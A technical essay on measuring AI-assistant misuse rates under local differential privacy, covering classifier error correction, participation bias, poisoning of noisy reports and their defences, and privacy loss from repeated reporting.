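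1. **Protected reports.** Any user may send one of these, and no protected report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another. Users with a sensitive label send only protected reports.
2. **Invertible reports.** Each of these can come from only one non-sensitive label, so it reveals the sender's true label with certainty.

The simplest example is Mangat's older survey method. People whose true answer is "yes" always say "yes", and the others say "yes" with a set probability. This makes a "yes" deniable, although a "no" is always true. At ε = 1, harmless users have to say "yes" 37% of the time. With a million answers, the standard error for a rare "yes" is 0.076 percentage points, compared with 0.096 for Warner's method, so Mangat's method needs about 37% fewer people for the same precision.

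The gain is similar for a list with 19 kinds of misuse and a non-sensitive "none". *Fundamental Limit of Discrete Distribution Estimation under Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives the lowest possible error under this guarantee, using the question "Have you violated a policy?" as an example. By its formulas, if nearly everyone is harmless, a million reports at ε = 1 give a standard error of about 0.146 percentage points for a rare kind of misuse, compared with 0.180 for subset selection. The developer could therefore match subset selection's accuracy with about a third fewer reports. At ε = 4, the reduction is only about a tenth.

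In the method with the lower error at ε = 1, a device with a misuse label sends a set of seven of the 19 kinds of misuse, and the set includes its own label 61% of the time. A harmless device sends "none" 39% of the time and otherwise a random set of seven. Each kind of misuse therefore appears in about 23% of the reports from harmless devices, compared with 24% under ordinary subset selection. Most of the false signals remain because harmless devices still have to report misuse often enough to hide the few devices that have a misuse label.

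Even this saving depends on nearly all users being harmless. Yoon and colleagues also considered the worst case for the true rates, where every user has a sensitive label. They proved that, for this list at ε = 1, the total error in that case equals what ordinary LDP would give for the 19 kinds of misuse alone. That case is unrealistic for an AI assistant, so the saving of a third is the better guide.

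Murakami and Kawamoto's methods help much more with non-sensitive categories than with sensitive ones. They showed that when most of the possible labels are non-sensitive and ε is fairly large, the methods are almost as accurate as collecting the true labels. But most labels on a misuse list are sensitive, and "none" may be the only exception.

A developer could declare some milder misuse non-sensitive. Suppose it did so for spam, 0.1% of devices had that label, and it collected a hundred million reports at ε = 1. About 40% of the devices with the spam label would report it openly, and no other device would. The standard error would fall from 0.018 to about 0.0005 percentage points, but each of these 40,000 or so reports would prove that its sender had used the assistant for spam. Because the method gains accuracy by giving up deniability, it cannot provide the same accuracy for categories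 where users need protection.

### Sending rare answers without noise

*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes treating rare and common values differently to stop outsiders from using a language model's logs to copy the model. Its central claim is that rare values can have "effective zero-ε" local privacy, which would be very attractive for counting misuse.

AlignDP sets a frequency threshold, such as 1%. The device adds RAPPOR noise to values more common than that and sends rarer values without noise. A central aggregator collects the reports, publishes corrected estimates for the common values, and withholds the individual rates of the rare ones.

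The argument for privacy rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Let α be the threshold and μ the true rate of a rare value. Among n independent users, the chance that the observed share of that value exceeds α is at most

exp(−2n(α − μ)²).

The inequality describes only how often a rare value appears in a large group, though Gaikwad interprets it as a limit on how well an observer can distinguish one rare value from another. It doesn't limit what a single report reveals about its sender, which is what ε measures. If a device sends "weapons" only when that is its true label, the report proves that the label is true, so no finite value of ε applies, including zero. Anyone who obtained the reports before the aggregator processed them would have an exact list of the people with rare labels.

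The simulation does not test this risk. It used 1,000 users and 10 fields, each with 20 categories, four of which were rare (0.25% each). The estimates for the common categories had small errors. An observer who saw the published output could not detect the rare categories, even after 100 queries, because the aggregator did not publish their individual rates. With 1,000 users, the inequality gives a limit of 89%, which would hardly constrain an observer.

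The privacy of the common values is also weaker than the paper states. Its formula gives ε = 1.1 at the simulation's noise level, but the correct value for the bit-vector method it describes is 2.2, because the bit vectors for two different categories differ in two positions.

AlignDP would also hide the rates that a safety team wants. With a threshold of 1%, all 20 problems that OpenAI tracks would count as rare, and the aggregator would withhold them all. Gaikwad acknowledges that a fixed threshold may not suit other data and that a rare value is not necessarily sensitive. Since the design already relies on the aggregator to keep exact labels secret, a developer could instead have the aggregator add central noise to the counts. At ε = 1, the developer could then publish counts for even the rarest categories with a standard error of about three people.

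## Can the labels and the reporters be relied on?

The error figures so far assume that every device assigns the right label, runs the right software and takes part. When misuse is rare, small departures from these assumptions can distort an estimate more than privacy noise does.

### False flags

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of conversations in which someone seeks help with a weapon (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). If 100 of a million conversations (0.01%) include such a request, it flags 90 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 92% of its flags are false, and the flagged share is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate.

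The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The correction for a classifier's mistakes has the same form as the estimator that corrects for a randomizer, because both change labels in much the same way. But the developer chooses the randomizer's probabilities and can only estimate the classifier's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains the usual method of running the classifier on a calibration sample with known true labels and counting its mistakes.

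In the weapons example, the formula gives (0.109% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%, which is the true rate. But if the false-positive rate is 0.11% and the developer believes it is 0.10%, the corrected estimate is 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.09%, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that false positives matter more than missed cases when violations are rare, because false positives can multiply the estimate while missed cases can only shrink it toward zero. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the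 weapons example it is nine tenths.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for documented pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier almost never flags a record that isn't a true case. The study therefore applied the correction only to records that an earlier screen had selected, 78% of which were true cases. A device could similarly run a second classifier on everything the first one flags. This would remove many false flags, but the developer would still need to know how many remained.

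A classifier can also miss most of what it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge in a live transaction service that recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the failure rate for that batch.

Counting users instead of conversations can make false flags a bigger problem. A harmless user with 20 conversations a week has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. If 0.01% of users ask about weapons, about 200 harmless users would be flagged for each user who does.

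### Confusion between categories

With k categories, the developer needs a confusion matrix M. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier assigns label i when j is correct. If t is the list of true rates, the classifier's labels have the rates Mt. The developer therefore takes the rates ĝ estimated from the noisy reports and computes

t̂ = M⁻¹ĝ.

Each corrected rate is a weighted sum of several noisy estimates. Some of the weights are larger than 1, so the correction amplifies the privacy noise.

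Correcting a yes/no label for the classifier's errors divides the standard error by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. With the classifier in the weapons example, the standard error grows by 11%, so the developer needs 24% more reports. If the sensitivity were 50%, the standard error would double and the developer would need four times as many.

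The standard error grows more when the classifier confuses two kinds of misuse. Suppose it labels 70% of fraud correctly, calls 20% of it malware and misses the rest, and makes the corresponding mistakes on malware. The corrected fraud rate is then about 1.56 times the fraud estimate minus 0.44 times the malware estimate. With a million subset selection reports, 20 categories and ε = 1, its standard error rises from 0.18 to about 0.29 percentage points, so the developer needs about 2.7 times as many reports to be as precise. If the developer had merged fraud and malware before collecting the reports, confusing them would not matter, and the standard error for the merged category would be about 0.20 points.

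### The accuracy of small classifiers

A classifier that runs on a phone has to be small. Researchers usually score such models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for sensitivity).

The best small models now do well on standard tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier that averages an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, with 91.8% precision and 90.5% recall. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a compact model that averages 87.7% and also identifies the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy, both of which a developer might want to count.

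But the scores vary widely between benchmarks. In the HaloGuard comparison, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored between 65% and 99%. This model has a strict and a loose setting. In *RealGuard* (2026), switching from strict to loose raised its F1 on one benchmark from 65% to 78% and lowered it on another from 91% to 77%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B scored 47% to 53% on the prompts in *TRACE* (2026), a newer benchmark on which two 0.6-billion-parameter models scored 84% to 90%.

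Harmful prompts also make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic. If half of the prompts in HaloGuard's tests were harmful, its precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 8%. If 0.01% of prompts in real traffic were harmful, that would produce about 900 false flags for each correct one. Everyday requests are easier to classify than test prompts, so the false-positive rate in real traffic is probably much lower. But it would have to be about 0.009% for even half of the flags to be correct, and a benchmark with a few thousand prompts cannot measure a rate that low.

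The number of false flags depends heavily on how many harmless conversations sound dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a classifier that wrongly flagged 4.00% of harmless prompts containing language associated with harm. If 1% of ordinary conversations were like these, for example because a nurse asked about overdoses or a novelist about poisons, they alone would produce false flags in 0.04% of conversations, four times the rate of true cases in the weapons example.

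### Checking the labels later

A developer that keeps conversations can find out how often its classifier is wrong. Pinterest sends a random subsample of its daily sample to human reviewers. When the measured rate jumps, it relabels the same items and has experts check those that affect the estimate most. If labeling errors caused the jump, it re-estimates the error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

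Inside an enclave, a larger model can check the smaller model's labels by labeling the same transcripts, but no person can settle disagreements, and both models may make the same mistake.

A developer cannot check randomized labels, because it has neither the label the device assigned nor the conversation. A device that still has the conversations could classify them again with a better model, but a second report would weaken the user's privacy.

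Supporters of local noise can reply that the developer needs only a calibration sample from people who agree to share their text. The sample doesn't have to be used to estimate how common misuse is, so the classifier only has to make mistakes on the volunteers' harmless conversations as often as on everyone else's. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than assuming that attackers volunteer as often as others. However, Dobi and colleagues warn that convenience samples can misstate error rates, so Pinterest draws its validation sample the same way as its main one.

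The sample would also have to be large. With a million harmless conversations, the developer could measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. After the correction, this adds an error of about 0.0035 points to the estimated misuse rate, which is 35% of a true rate of 0.01% but 3.5% of a true rate of 0.1%. A calibration sample could therefore make noisy reports usable for the more common kinds of misuse. For the rarest, the developer would need several million conversations with reliable labels.

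Sensitivity is harder to measure, because few volunteers will share real attacks, but errors in it distort the estimate less. If the developer assumes a sensitivity of 90% when it is actually 60%, the estimate is a third too low. The developer could test the classifier on known attacks from past investigations, though new attacks may be harder to recognize.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, which takes the true rate in the calibration sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the flagged share in the full data and the flagged share in the sample. The flagged share in the full data could come from noisy reports. But PPI++ relies on the sample being representative, so it would suit a random sample better than a group of volunteers.

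### Who takes part

Even perfect labels describe only the people whose devices send them. If 30% of ordinary users switch reporting on, but only 10% of those who misuse the assistant do, the measured rate will be about a third of the true rate, however many reports arrive. Trends would still be meaningful if both shares stayed the same, but news coverage of the reporting system could easily change one of those shares.

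*Aggregate security telemetry*, from the security product HOL Guard, requires that any future figures be described as observations among users who opted in, not as prevalence among all AI users. HOL Guard has evaluated differential privacy but does not use it, and has not yet published any figures.

Supporters of local noise hope that people will be more willing to take part if they can deny what their report suggests. The closest evidence, from surveys with randomized response, is mixed. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) combined 6 studies that checked individual answers against the truth and 32 that compared randomized response with other methods. On average, randomized response gave more valid results than direct questions, but the results varied widely. *Controlling social desirability bias* notes that in some later studies its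 estimates were no different from those of direct questions, lower, or even negative.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested whether the method makes people more honest. They recruited 6,505 people online to play one of two dice games in which players could cheat to win $2. They then asked the players, either directly or by one of three randomized methods, whether they had played honestly.

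In the first game, players privately predicted a die roll and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheater, but honest players would be right only one time in six, so the researchers could work out that about 25% had cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it. Two of the randomized methods did not significantly raise that share. In the third, the crosswise model, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This method raised the share to almost 30%.

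The crosswise model also led about 11% of the honest players to "admit" cheating, presumably because some misunderstood or ignored the instructions. In the second game, where the system recorded the rolls, only about 5% cheated. The crosswise model overestimated that rate by about 8 percentage points, while direct questions gave roughly the right figure. Another method, in which some people are randomly assigned to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, gave a slightly negative estimate, which can happen when people do not follow the instructions.

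Höglinger and Jann concluded that none of the randomized methods outperformed direct questions. The crosswise model would have ranked best if they had only checked whether a method raised admissions. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) dispute that random answers explain the crosswise model's higher figures.

Software on a device does not misread instructions, so the false admissions do not carry over to AI assistants, but the cheaters' reluctance to admit cheating may. Even with the most successful method, about 70% of those who cheated in the first game did not admit it. Someone who asks an AI for help with fraud has much more to lose, and can avoid the question by leaving the reporting switched off.

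### How much one false report counts

Anyone who controls a device can change its software and send any report they like. The server scales up each report to correct for the noise, so it scales up false reports too. With subset selection, 20 categories and ε = 1, a report that includes "weapons" adds (1 − q)/(p − q), or about 3.2 users, to the estimated number of weapons users, while one that omits it subtracts q/(p − q), or about 1.0 user.

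False reports have the same weights as honest ones, but if they all include the same category, they don't average out to the true count as honest reports do. The table shows how much one report adds to the estimate for a category it includes and how much it subtracts from the estimate for a category it leaves out.

| Method | Category named | Category not named |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label, central noise | +1 | 0 |
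| Yes/no randomized response, ε = 1 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Subset selection, 20 categories, ε = 1 | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| k-ary randomized response, 20 categories, ε = 1 | +12.1 | −0.6 |
| k-ary randomized response, 20 categories, ε = 4 | +1.4 | −0.02 |

If one user in 10,000 asks about weapons, a million users include 100 such people. In that case, 31 false reports would double the estimate on average, and 100 could reduce it to zero. But with so few reports, the standard error is 1,800 users, which would hide either change.

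Collecting more reports reduces the noise but not the error from a fixed share of false reports. If there were a billion users, including 100,000 weapons users, the estimate of weapons users would have a standard error of 57,000. If 0.1% of the reports were false and all named weapons, they would add 3.2 million to the estimate, 32 times the true number. A software fault that made 0.1% of devices send the same report could distort the estimate as much as an attack.

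The people of interest could also hide themselves. If all 100,000 weapons users sent reports that left the category out, the estimate would fall below zero, to about minus 100,000.

### General limits

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, derived the largest possible effect for three common methods. If a share β of the reports is false, the estimate for one rare category can rise by up to

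β(1 + (k − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

with k-ary randomized response, and by up to

β(2 + 2/(e^ε − 1))

with optimized unary encoding or optimized local hashing. The second limit does not depend on the length of the list. Both grow as ε shrinks, so stronger privacy gives false reports more influence.

With optimized unary encoding, one false report can contain many categories. When 5% of users were fake and promoted ten categories, the estimates for those categories rose by a total of 158 percentage points. Subset selection is somewhat safer against this because the server can reject any report that does not contain exactly five categories.

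Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved limits for every method in which each device sends a single message without further exchanges. Suppose someone controls m of n devices. For a yes/no question, no such method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly m/(εn), in addition to the ordinary noise. For k categories, the errors can add up to about

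(m/n) × √k/ε,

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the same people could only lie about their true labels, the total would be about m/n. With 20 categories and ε = 1, √k/ε is about 4.5.

They also calculated a breakdown point, the share of corrupt devices above which no method can give useful estimates for the whole list. With k categories, it is roughly ε/√k. At ε = 1, that is about 22% for 20 categories and 6% for 315. An estimate for a single rare category becomes useless at a much smaller share of corrupt devices.

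The proof shows that manipulated reports can look almost the same as honest reports from a population with different true rates. Statistical filters may therefore catch particular attacks, but they cannot rule out every attack. Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend checking that devices run the correct software, or using cryptography to get the effect of adding noise centrally.

With the one-bit version of local hashing at ε = 1, a false report can raise or lower the estimate for a category by at most about 2.2 users. Compared with subset selection, this method makes misuse harder to exaggerate but easier to hide, and the developer needs about 45% more reports for the same precision.

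### Defences

Early defences worked only in some cases. Cao and colleagues rescaled the estimates so that none was negative and they summed to 100%, which cut the 158-point rise to 46 points. Looking for suspicious patterns in the reports cut the rise almost to zero. But with local hashing, ten promoted categories still gained 43 points after both steps.

*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the detection of false reports. Its method had an F1 of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for the earlier method. When attackers disguised their reports better, a second test detected the attack in almost all settings but did not identify which reports were false. Neither test can detect someone who runs the correct software on a false label, because their reports look like an honest user's.

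These defences may do little for a rare misuse category. About 24% of honest subset selection reports include "weapons" by chance, so a false report that includes it does not stand out. If false reports raise the "weapons" estimate from 0.01% to 0.33%, all the estimates can still be positive. Rescaling would then change nothing, because subset selection estimates always sum to 100%.

Cryptographic proofs are more promising. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, Sun, Imola and He (2026) make each device commit to its label and its share of the random numbers before the server supplies another share. The device then proves that it computed its report correctly, without revealing the label. This took less than half a second per device on average in their tests, which measured the computation on server hardware and simulated the network delay.

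A device can still refuse to send a report that came out unfavorably. Sun and colleagues proved that for three common methods, attackers limited to this tactic cause less total error than attackers who can forge reports, by a factor proportional to √k. They did not study subset selection, but its formulas suggest a smaller reduction for a single category. A device that lies about its label and sends only the reports that include "weapons" would add about 1.5 users to the estimate on average, compared with 3.2 for a forged report and 1 for a false label alone. Verity, an earlier protocol, prevents devices from choosing which reports to send by hiding each report from the device that sends it, but the device and the server each needed more than 20 minutes of computation for a yes/no question.

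Sun and colleagues also designed checks that need no change to the devices. The server looks for reports that are too similar, or limits unusually large counts. In their experiments, these checks reduced errors, but by less than proofs did.

The developer can also move the noise off the device. In *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025), each device encrypts its true label. A shuffler that cannot read the labels randomly drops some and adds dummy ones before passing them on. A false report then counts as about one user whatever ε is, and the squared error was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than with existing shuffling methods. But if the shuffler works with the analyst, together they can read every exact label. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle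 Model* (2026) uses trusted processors for a similar design, in which attackers can only lie about their labels.

### Central noise and retained conversations

Local noise is not the only approach with these problems, and some affect every design.

| Problem | Noise on the device | Central noise after protected collection | Retained conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors | Cannot be checked from the reports | A model can check them if the enclave holds the text | People and models can check them |
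| People who do not take part | Missing if reporting is optional | Missing if uploading is optional | Missing if the developer does not keep or use their data |
| A false label or an insincere request | Counts as one user | Counts as one user | Counts as one user, but investigators can examine it |
| A forged report | Counts as up to 3.2 users | Counts as one user | Not possible if the provider assigns the label |

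Google's analysis of Recorder transcripts and OpenAI's published rates also leave out people who do not share their data, so those samples may be just as unrepresentative as one collected with local differential privacy. Retained logs leave out people who run models on their own computers.

Central noise does not stop someone from creating a thousand accounts and sending a thousand false labels. If one user in 10,000 asks about weapons, fake accounts making up 0.01% of the total could double an exact count. A count based on retained conversations is easier to defend, because investigators can see when a thousand accounts have sent nearly identical prompts and exclude those accounts.

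A cloud provider that randomizes its own labels when it deletes prompts avoids forged reports, because users never control the randomizer. It can also measure its classifier's errors before it deletes the prompts. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines needs their cooperation to prevent forgery or measure errors, although local noise protects users most in this setting.

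## What repeated reporting does to privacy

To tell whether fraud requests are rising, a safety team needs a new estimate every week or month, so devices have to report repeatedly. If each report gets fresh noise, averaging the reports over time gradually reveals the user's true label.

### How losses add up

*Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) restates the composition rule, under which the ε values of repeated reports add up. Weekly reports at ε = 1 can therefore reach a total of ε = 52 over a year. The same year of reports could then be e^52 (about 4 × 10²²) times as likely under one label as under another, which is no protection in practice.

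The worst case is rare, but typical reports also reveal a lot. Suppose a user asks about weapons every week, and the device uses subset selection with 20 categories at ε = 1. An observer who can link the reports initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the user's label is always "weapons" and a 99% chance that it is always "none". A reported set that includes "weapons" but not "none" multiplies the odds of "weapons" by 2.7, and the reverse divides them by 2.7. About 38% of this user's reports raise the odds and 14% lower them.

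After ten weeks, a typical run of reports raises the observer's suspicion of "weapons" from 1% to about 10%, and the highest possible suspicion is 99.6%. For about one such user in six, the observer by then thinks "weapons" is more likely than not. After a year, that is true for about 95% of them.

Repeated reports also help an observer with no prior suspicion. If all 20 labels start out equally likely and the true one stays the same, the observer's chance of guessing it rises from 9.5% after one report to about 40% after ten. With the coin survey's odds, Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if someone answers "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that their true answer is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴.

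Repeated reports can reveal information about a person even if their label changes between reports. Researchers at Imperial College London (2022) describe "pool inference" attacks, in which an attacker sorts possible values into pools and uses several of a user's reports to infer which pool the user prefers. An attacker could put fraud, malware and spam in one pool and use someone's reports to test whether their labels tend to come from it.

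*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi and Palamidessi, 2022) proves that if every report reveals at least some small amount α about that week's value, the privacy loss for the full sequence of values exceeds any total limit ε after ε/α reports. A scheme that runs indefinitely must therefore protect something less than the full sequence.

### Per report, per conversation or per user

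The same noise can support very different promises. Take a user who holds 20 conversations a week.

| What ε = 1 covers | What the device may send | Possible total for the user in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | One report per conversation | 1,040 |
| Each weekly report | One report per week | 52 |
| The user, for a quarter | One report per quarter | 4 |
| The user, for a year | One report per year | 1 |

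A misuse programme should promise protection per user over a stated period, because the danger is that someone will identify a user as a person who asks about weapons, and it hardly matters which conversation reveals this. A promise of "ε = 1 per report" would be accurate in every row of the table, so users learn almost nothing from it unless the developer also limits the number of reports.

The limit should apply to accounts where possible, because a person with a phone and a laptop could otherwise send twice as many reports. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest collecting reports per account, with all of a person's devices sharing one stored noisy answer.

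Some researchers use a sliding window instead of fixed periods. *PLDP-IDS* (2026), a paper on endless data streams, gives each user a personal window of w reports and a personal budget, and the total privacy loss within any window must stay within that budget. A window prevents a device from reporting on the last day of one quarter and the first day of the next, but the total loss can still grow over the years.

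### Apple's daily budget

Apple's early use of local differential privacy shows how repeated reporting can weaken a guarantee that is reasonable for a single record. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software and examined its settings files in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system renewed its privacy budget every day, so a user's total privacy loss could keep growing.

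| Data | ε per record | Records allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual limit there was 6 a day. The limit was 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day. Unused allowance rolled over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji records in two days. Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit.

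Apple disputed the findings. According to Wired, the company said that sharing was optional, that the researchers had added up privacy losses from data types it never combined, and that it kept no identifiers that could tie reports to a person. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves badly. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, gave the example of a phone that reports a one-in-a-million medical condition at ε = 14. The company would be about 50% sure that the user had the condition after one upload and almost certain after two.

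Apple's objection to adding up privacy loss across data types is partly reasonable, but emoji alone could reach ε = 365 in a year. Removing identifiers is a better defence, since an observer who cannot link a user's reports cannot combine them. But it requires users to trust what happens on Apple's servers, and local noise was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Apple published its settings in a later overview, *Differential Privacy*, and conceded that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that user's activity. Most features had an ε of 4 and a limit of one or two reports a day. If those limits apply to each feature separately, the total ε can reach 38 a day. The digital-rights group Access Now credited Apple with not storing identifiers, but noted that the company had not refuted the finding that privacy loss has no limit in the long run. Apple's 2025 account of its methods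 for Apple Intelligence gives no lifetime limit either.

### Storing the noisy answer

RAPPOR, Google's system for Chrome, prevents averaging by reusing the same noise:

1. The first time a value occurs, the device randomizes it and stores the result. Erlingsson and colleagues call this the permanent randomized response.
2. Whenever that value occurs again, the device starts from the stored answer.
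3. Before sending a report, it adds a second, fresh layer of noise, called the instantaneous randomized response.

An observer with unlimited reports can average out the fresh noise and learn the stored answer, but not the true answer. The fresh noise makes any single report more private and prevents observers from using the stored answer to track the user.

The second layer also reduces accuracy. *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) extends the two layers to other frequency oracles. In the version based on optimized unary encoding, the error is the same as with one layer at the ε of a single report, which is smaller than the ε of the stored answer. If the stored answer has ε = 1 and each report has ε = 0.5, the developer needs about 4.3 times as many reports for the same accuracy as with one layer at ε = 1. With both layers and 100 million users, the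 standard error is 0.040 percentage points.

Storing answers also makes long-run averages less precise but comparisons between weeks more precise. Suppose 100 million devices send stored subset selection answers at ε = 1 without the fresh layer. Most devices send the same report each week, so a quarterly average is hardly more precise than a weekly estimate. Its standard error stays near 0.018 percentage points, whereas fresh noise each week would bring it down to 0.005. When the developer compares two weeks, however, the shared errors cancel. If 1% of users change labels between them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0025 percentage points, a tenth of what it would be with fresh noise.

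Those changes are also easy to see in an individual's reports. Suppose a user has the label "none" for 51 weeks and "weapons" for one. The device sends one stored set 51 times and almost certainly a different set once. Ding and colleagues point out that such a switch reveals only that the value changed, not what it was before or after. That may be harmless for app usage, but nearly everyone's usual misuse label is "none", so a switch is strong evidence of some kind of misuse. The fresh layer can hide a single unusual week but not a change that lasts for months.

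Each new label adds a new stored answer. In the worst case, a user who passes through all 20 categories reaches a total of ε = 20, and one who moves only between "none" and "weapons" reaches 2. These totals cover only which labels the user had, not when they changed. Protection is weaker still when a user's values are related. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of reporting someone's age in days every day, where each value is new but follows from the one before.

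### Rounding before storing

Microsoft wanted to measure app usage in seconds, which changes every day, so a stored answer for each exact value would have protected little. Ding and colleagues therefore round the values first, as in this example with whole hours:

1. Each device picks a random cut-off once, such as 35 minutes. It rounds usage up to the next hour if the extra minutes reach the cut-off, and down otherwise.
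2. It draws and stores one random bit for each whole number of hours.
3. It reports the stored bit for the rounded value, after sometimes flipping it.

Small daily changes usually leave the rounded value unchanged. The rounding cut-off varies between devices, so a usage time of 2 hours 40 minutes becomes three hours on about two thirds of them and two hours on the rest, which keeps the average correct. Ding and colleagues report accuracy comparable or even equal to that of a one-time collection.

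Misuse labels have no order, so a device cannot round "fraud" towards "none". This makes Microsoft's method for histograms more relevant. Each device permanently follows d randomly chosen categories and stores noisy yes/no answers about them. A device that follows only one category needs two stored answers, so its total privacy loss is at most 2ε.

Arcolezi and Palamidessi tested this on four datasets. The server could spot every change for essentially all users when devices followed every category, but for at most 0.005% of users when devices followed only one. However, if each device follows only one category, each estimate uses only a fraction of the devices. With 20 categories, 100 million users and ε = 1, Microsoft's formula then gives a standard error of 0.089 points. The formula adds more noise than necessary for a single category at that ε, and a better setting would lower the error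 to 0.043 points.

### Longitudinal local hashing

Arcolezi and Palamidessi's own method, LOLOHA, reduces the number of stored answers by hashing:

1. The device picks a random hash function that sorts the categories into g groups, often just two. It sends the function to the server once and keeps using it.
2. The first time a label from a group occurs, the device applies randomized response to the group number and stores the result.
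3. For each report, it takes the stored result for the current group and randomizes it again.

The total privacy loss is at most g times the ε of a stored answer, where g is the number of groups, however many categories there are. With two groups and a stored ε of 1, the maximum is 2. In tests with 80 to 260 rounds of collection, the two-group version used about 15 to 25 times less privacy budget than methods that store an answer for every value, with similar accuracy at strong privacy settings. With 100 million users, a stored ε of 1 and a single-report ε of 0.5, the standard error is 0.041 points.

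Hashing also hides many changes of label. About half the time, "none" and "weapons" fall into the same group, so switching between them doesn't change a user's stored answer. When they fall into different groups, the two stored answers are still the same about 39% of the time. Overall, even an observer who had learned the stored answers would see no change for about 70% of the users who switch.

However, the fixed hash function can identify a device over time. Arcolezi and Palamidessi suggest using a trusted shuffler to break the link between a device and its reports. LOLOHA is probably the best of these options for a developer that needs weekly data from the same people, but its guarantee, too, covers the labels and not the timing of reports.

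### Spending the budget only on changes

If misuse rates are stable, most weekly reports give the developer no new information. In *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018), devices vote on whether the last published estimate is out of date. Each device compares its recent data with its data at the last update. If the gap is large, it votes more confidently, and this uses more of its privacy budget. The server collects a new estimate only when enough devices vote for one.

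Votes and estimates share the privacy budget, so splitting ε = 1 evenly between them would roughly double the standard error of each estimate, to about 0.038 percentage points with 100 million users. The votes are noisy too, so the server can detect a change only if many users vote for an update. A tenfold rise in a type of misuse, from 0.01% to 0.1% of users, would probably not trigger an update.

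*Randomize the Future* (2021) instead tracks changes in a yes/no value and examines whether the error can grow more slowly than the number of changes. According to Arcolezi and Palamidessi, methods of this type assume a limit on how often each value changes, and their accuracy falls in proportion to the number of changes or somewhat more slowly. They suit a population in which most people always report "none", but a user who alternates every week would exceed the limit.

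### A rotating panel for quarterly trends

The simplest remedy is to ask each user only once per period. A developer with 100 million users could randomly divide them into 13 groups of about 7.7 million, one for each week of the quarter. In its group's week, each device reports that week's label through subset selection at ε = 1, with 20 categories.

The weekly standard error for a rare category is 1.80/√7,700,000, or 0.065 percentage points. Averaging the 13 weekly estimates divides it by √13, which gives a quarterly standard error of 0.018 points. That is as precise as asking all 100 million users once. The table compares this panel with three alternatives.

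| Design | Weekly standard error | Quarterly standard error | Largest total ε per user in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports weekly, ε = 1 | 0.018 points | 0.005 points | 52 |
| Everyone reports weekly, ε = 1/13 | 0.25 points | 0.068 points | 4 |
| 13 groups, each user reports once a quarter, ε = 1 | 0.065 points | 0.018 points | 4 |
| 52 groups, each user reports once a year, ε = 1 | 0.13 points | 0.036 points | 1 |

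With the same yearly total of ε = 4, dividing the users into 13 groups produces about a quarter of the error that comes from dividing the budget, where everyone reports weekly with more noise.

At three standard errors, the 13-group panel can detect a rate as low as 0.19% in a single week, or a change of about 0.27 percentage points from one week to the next. For quarterly figures, the limits are 0.054% and 0.076 percentage points, the same as for a single round of 100 million reports.

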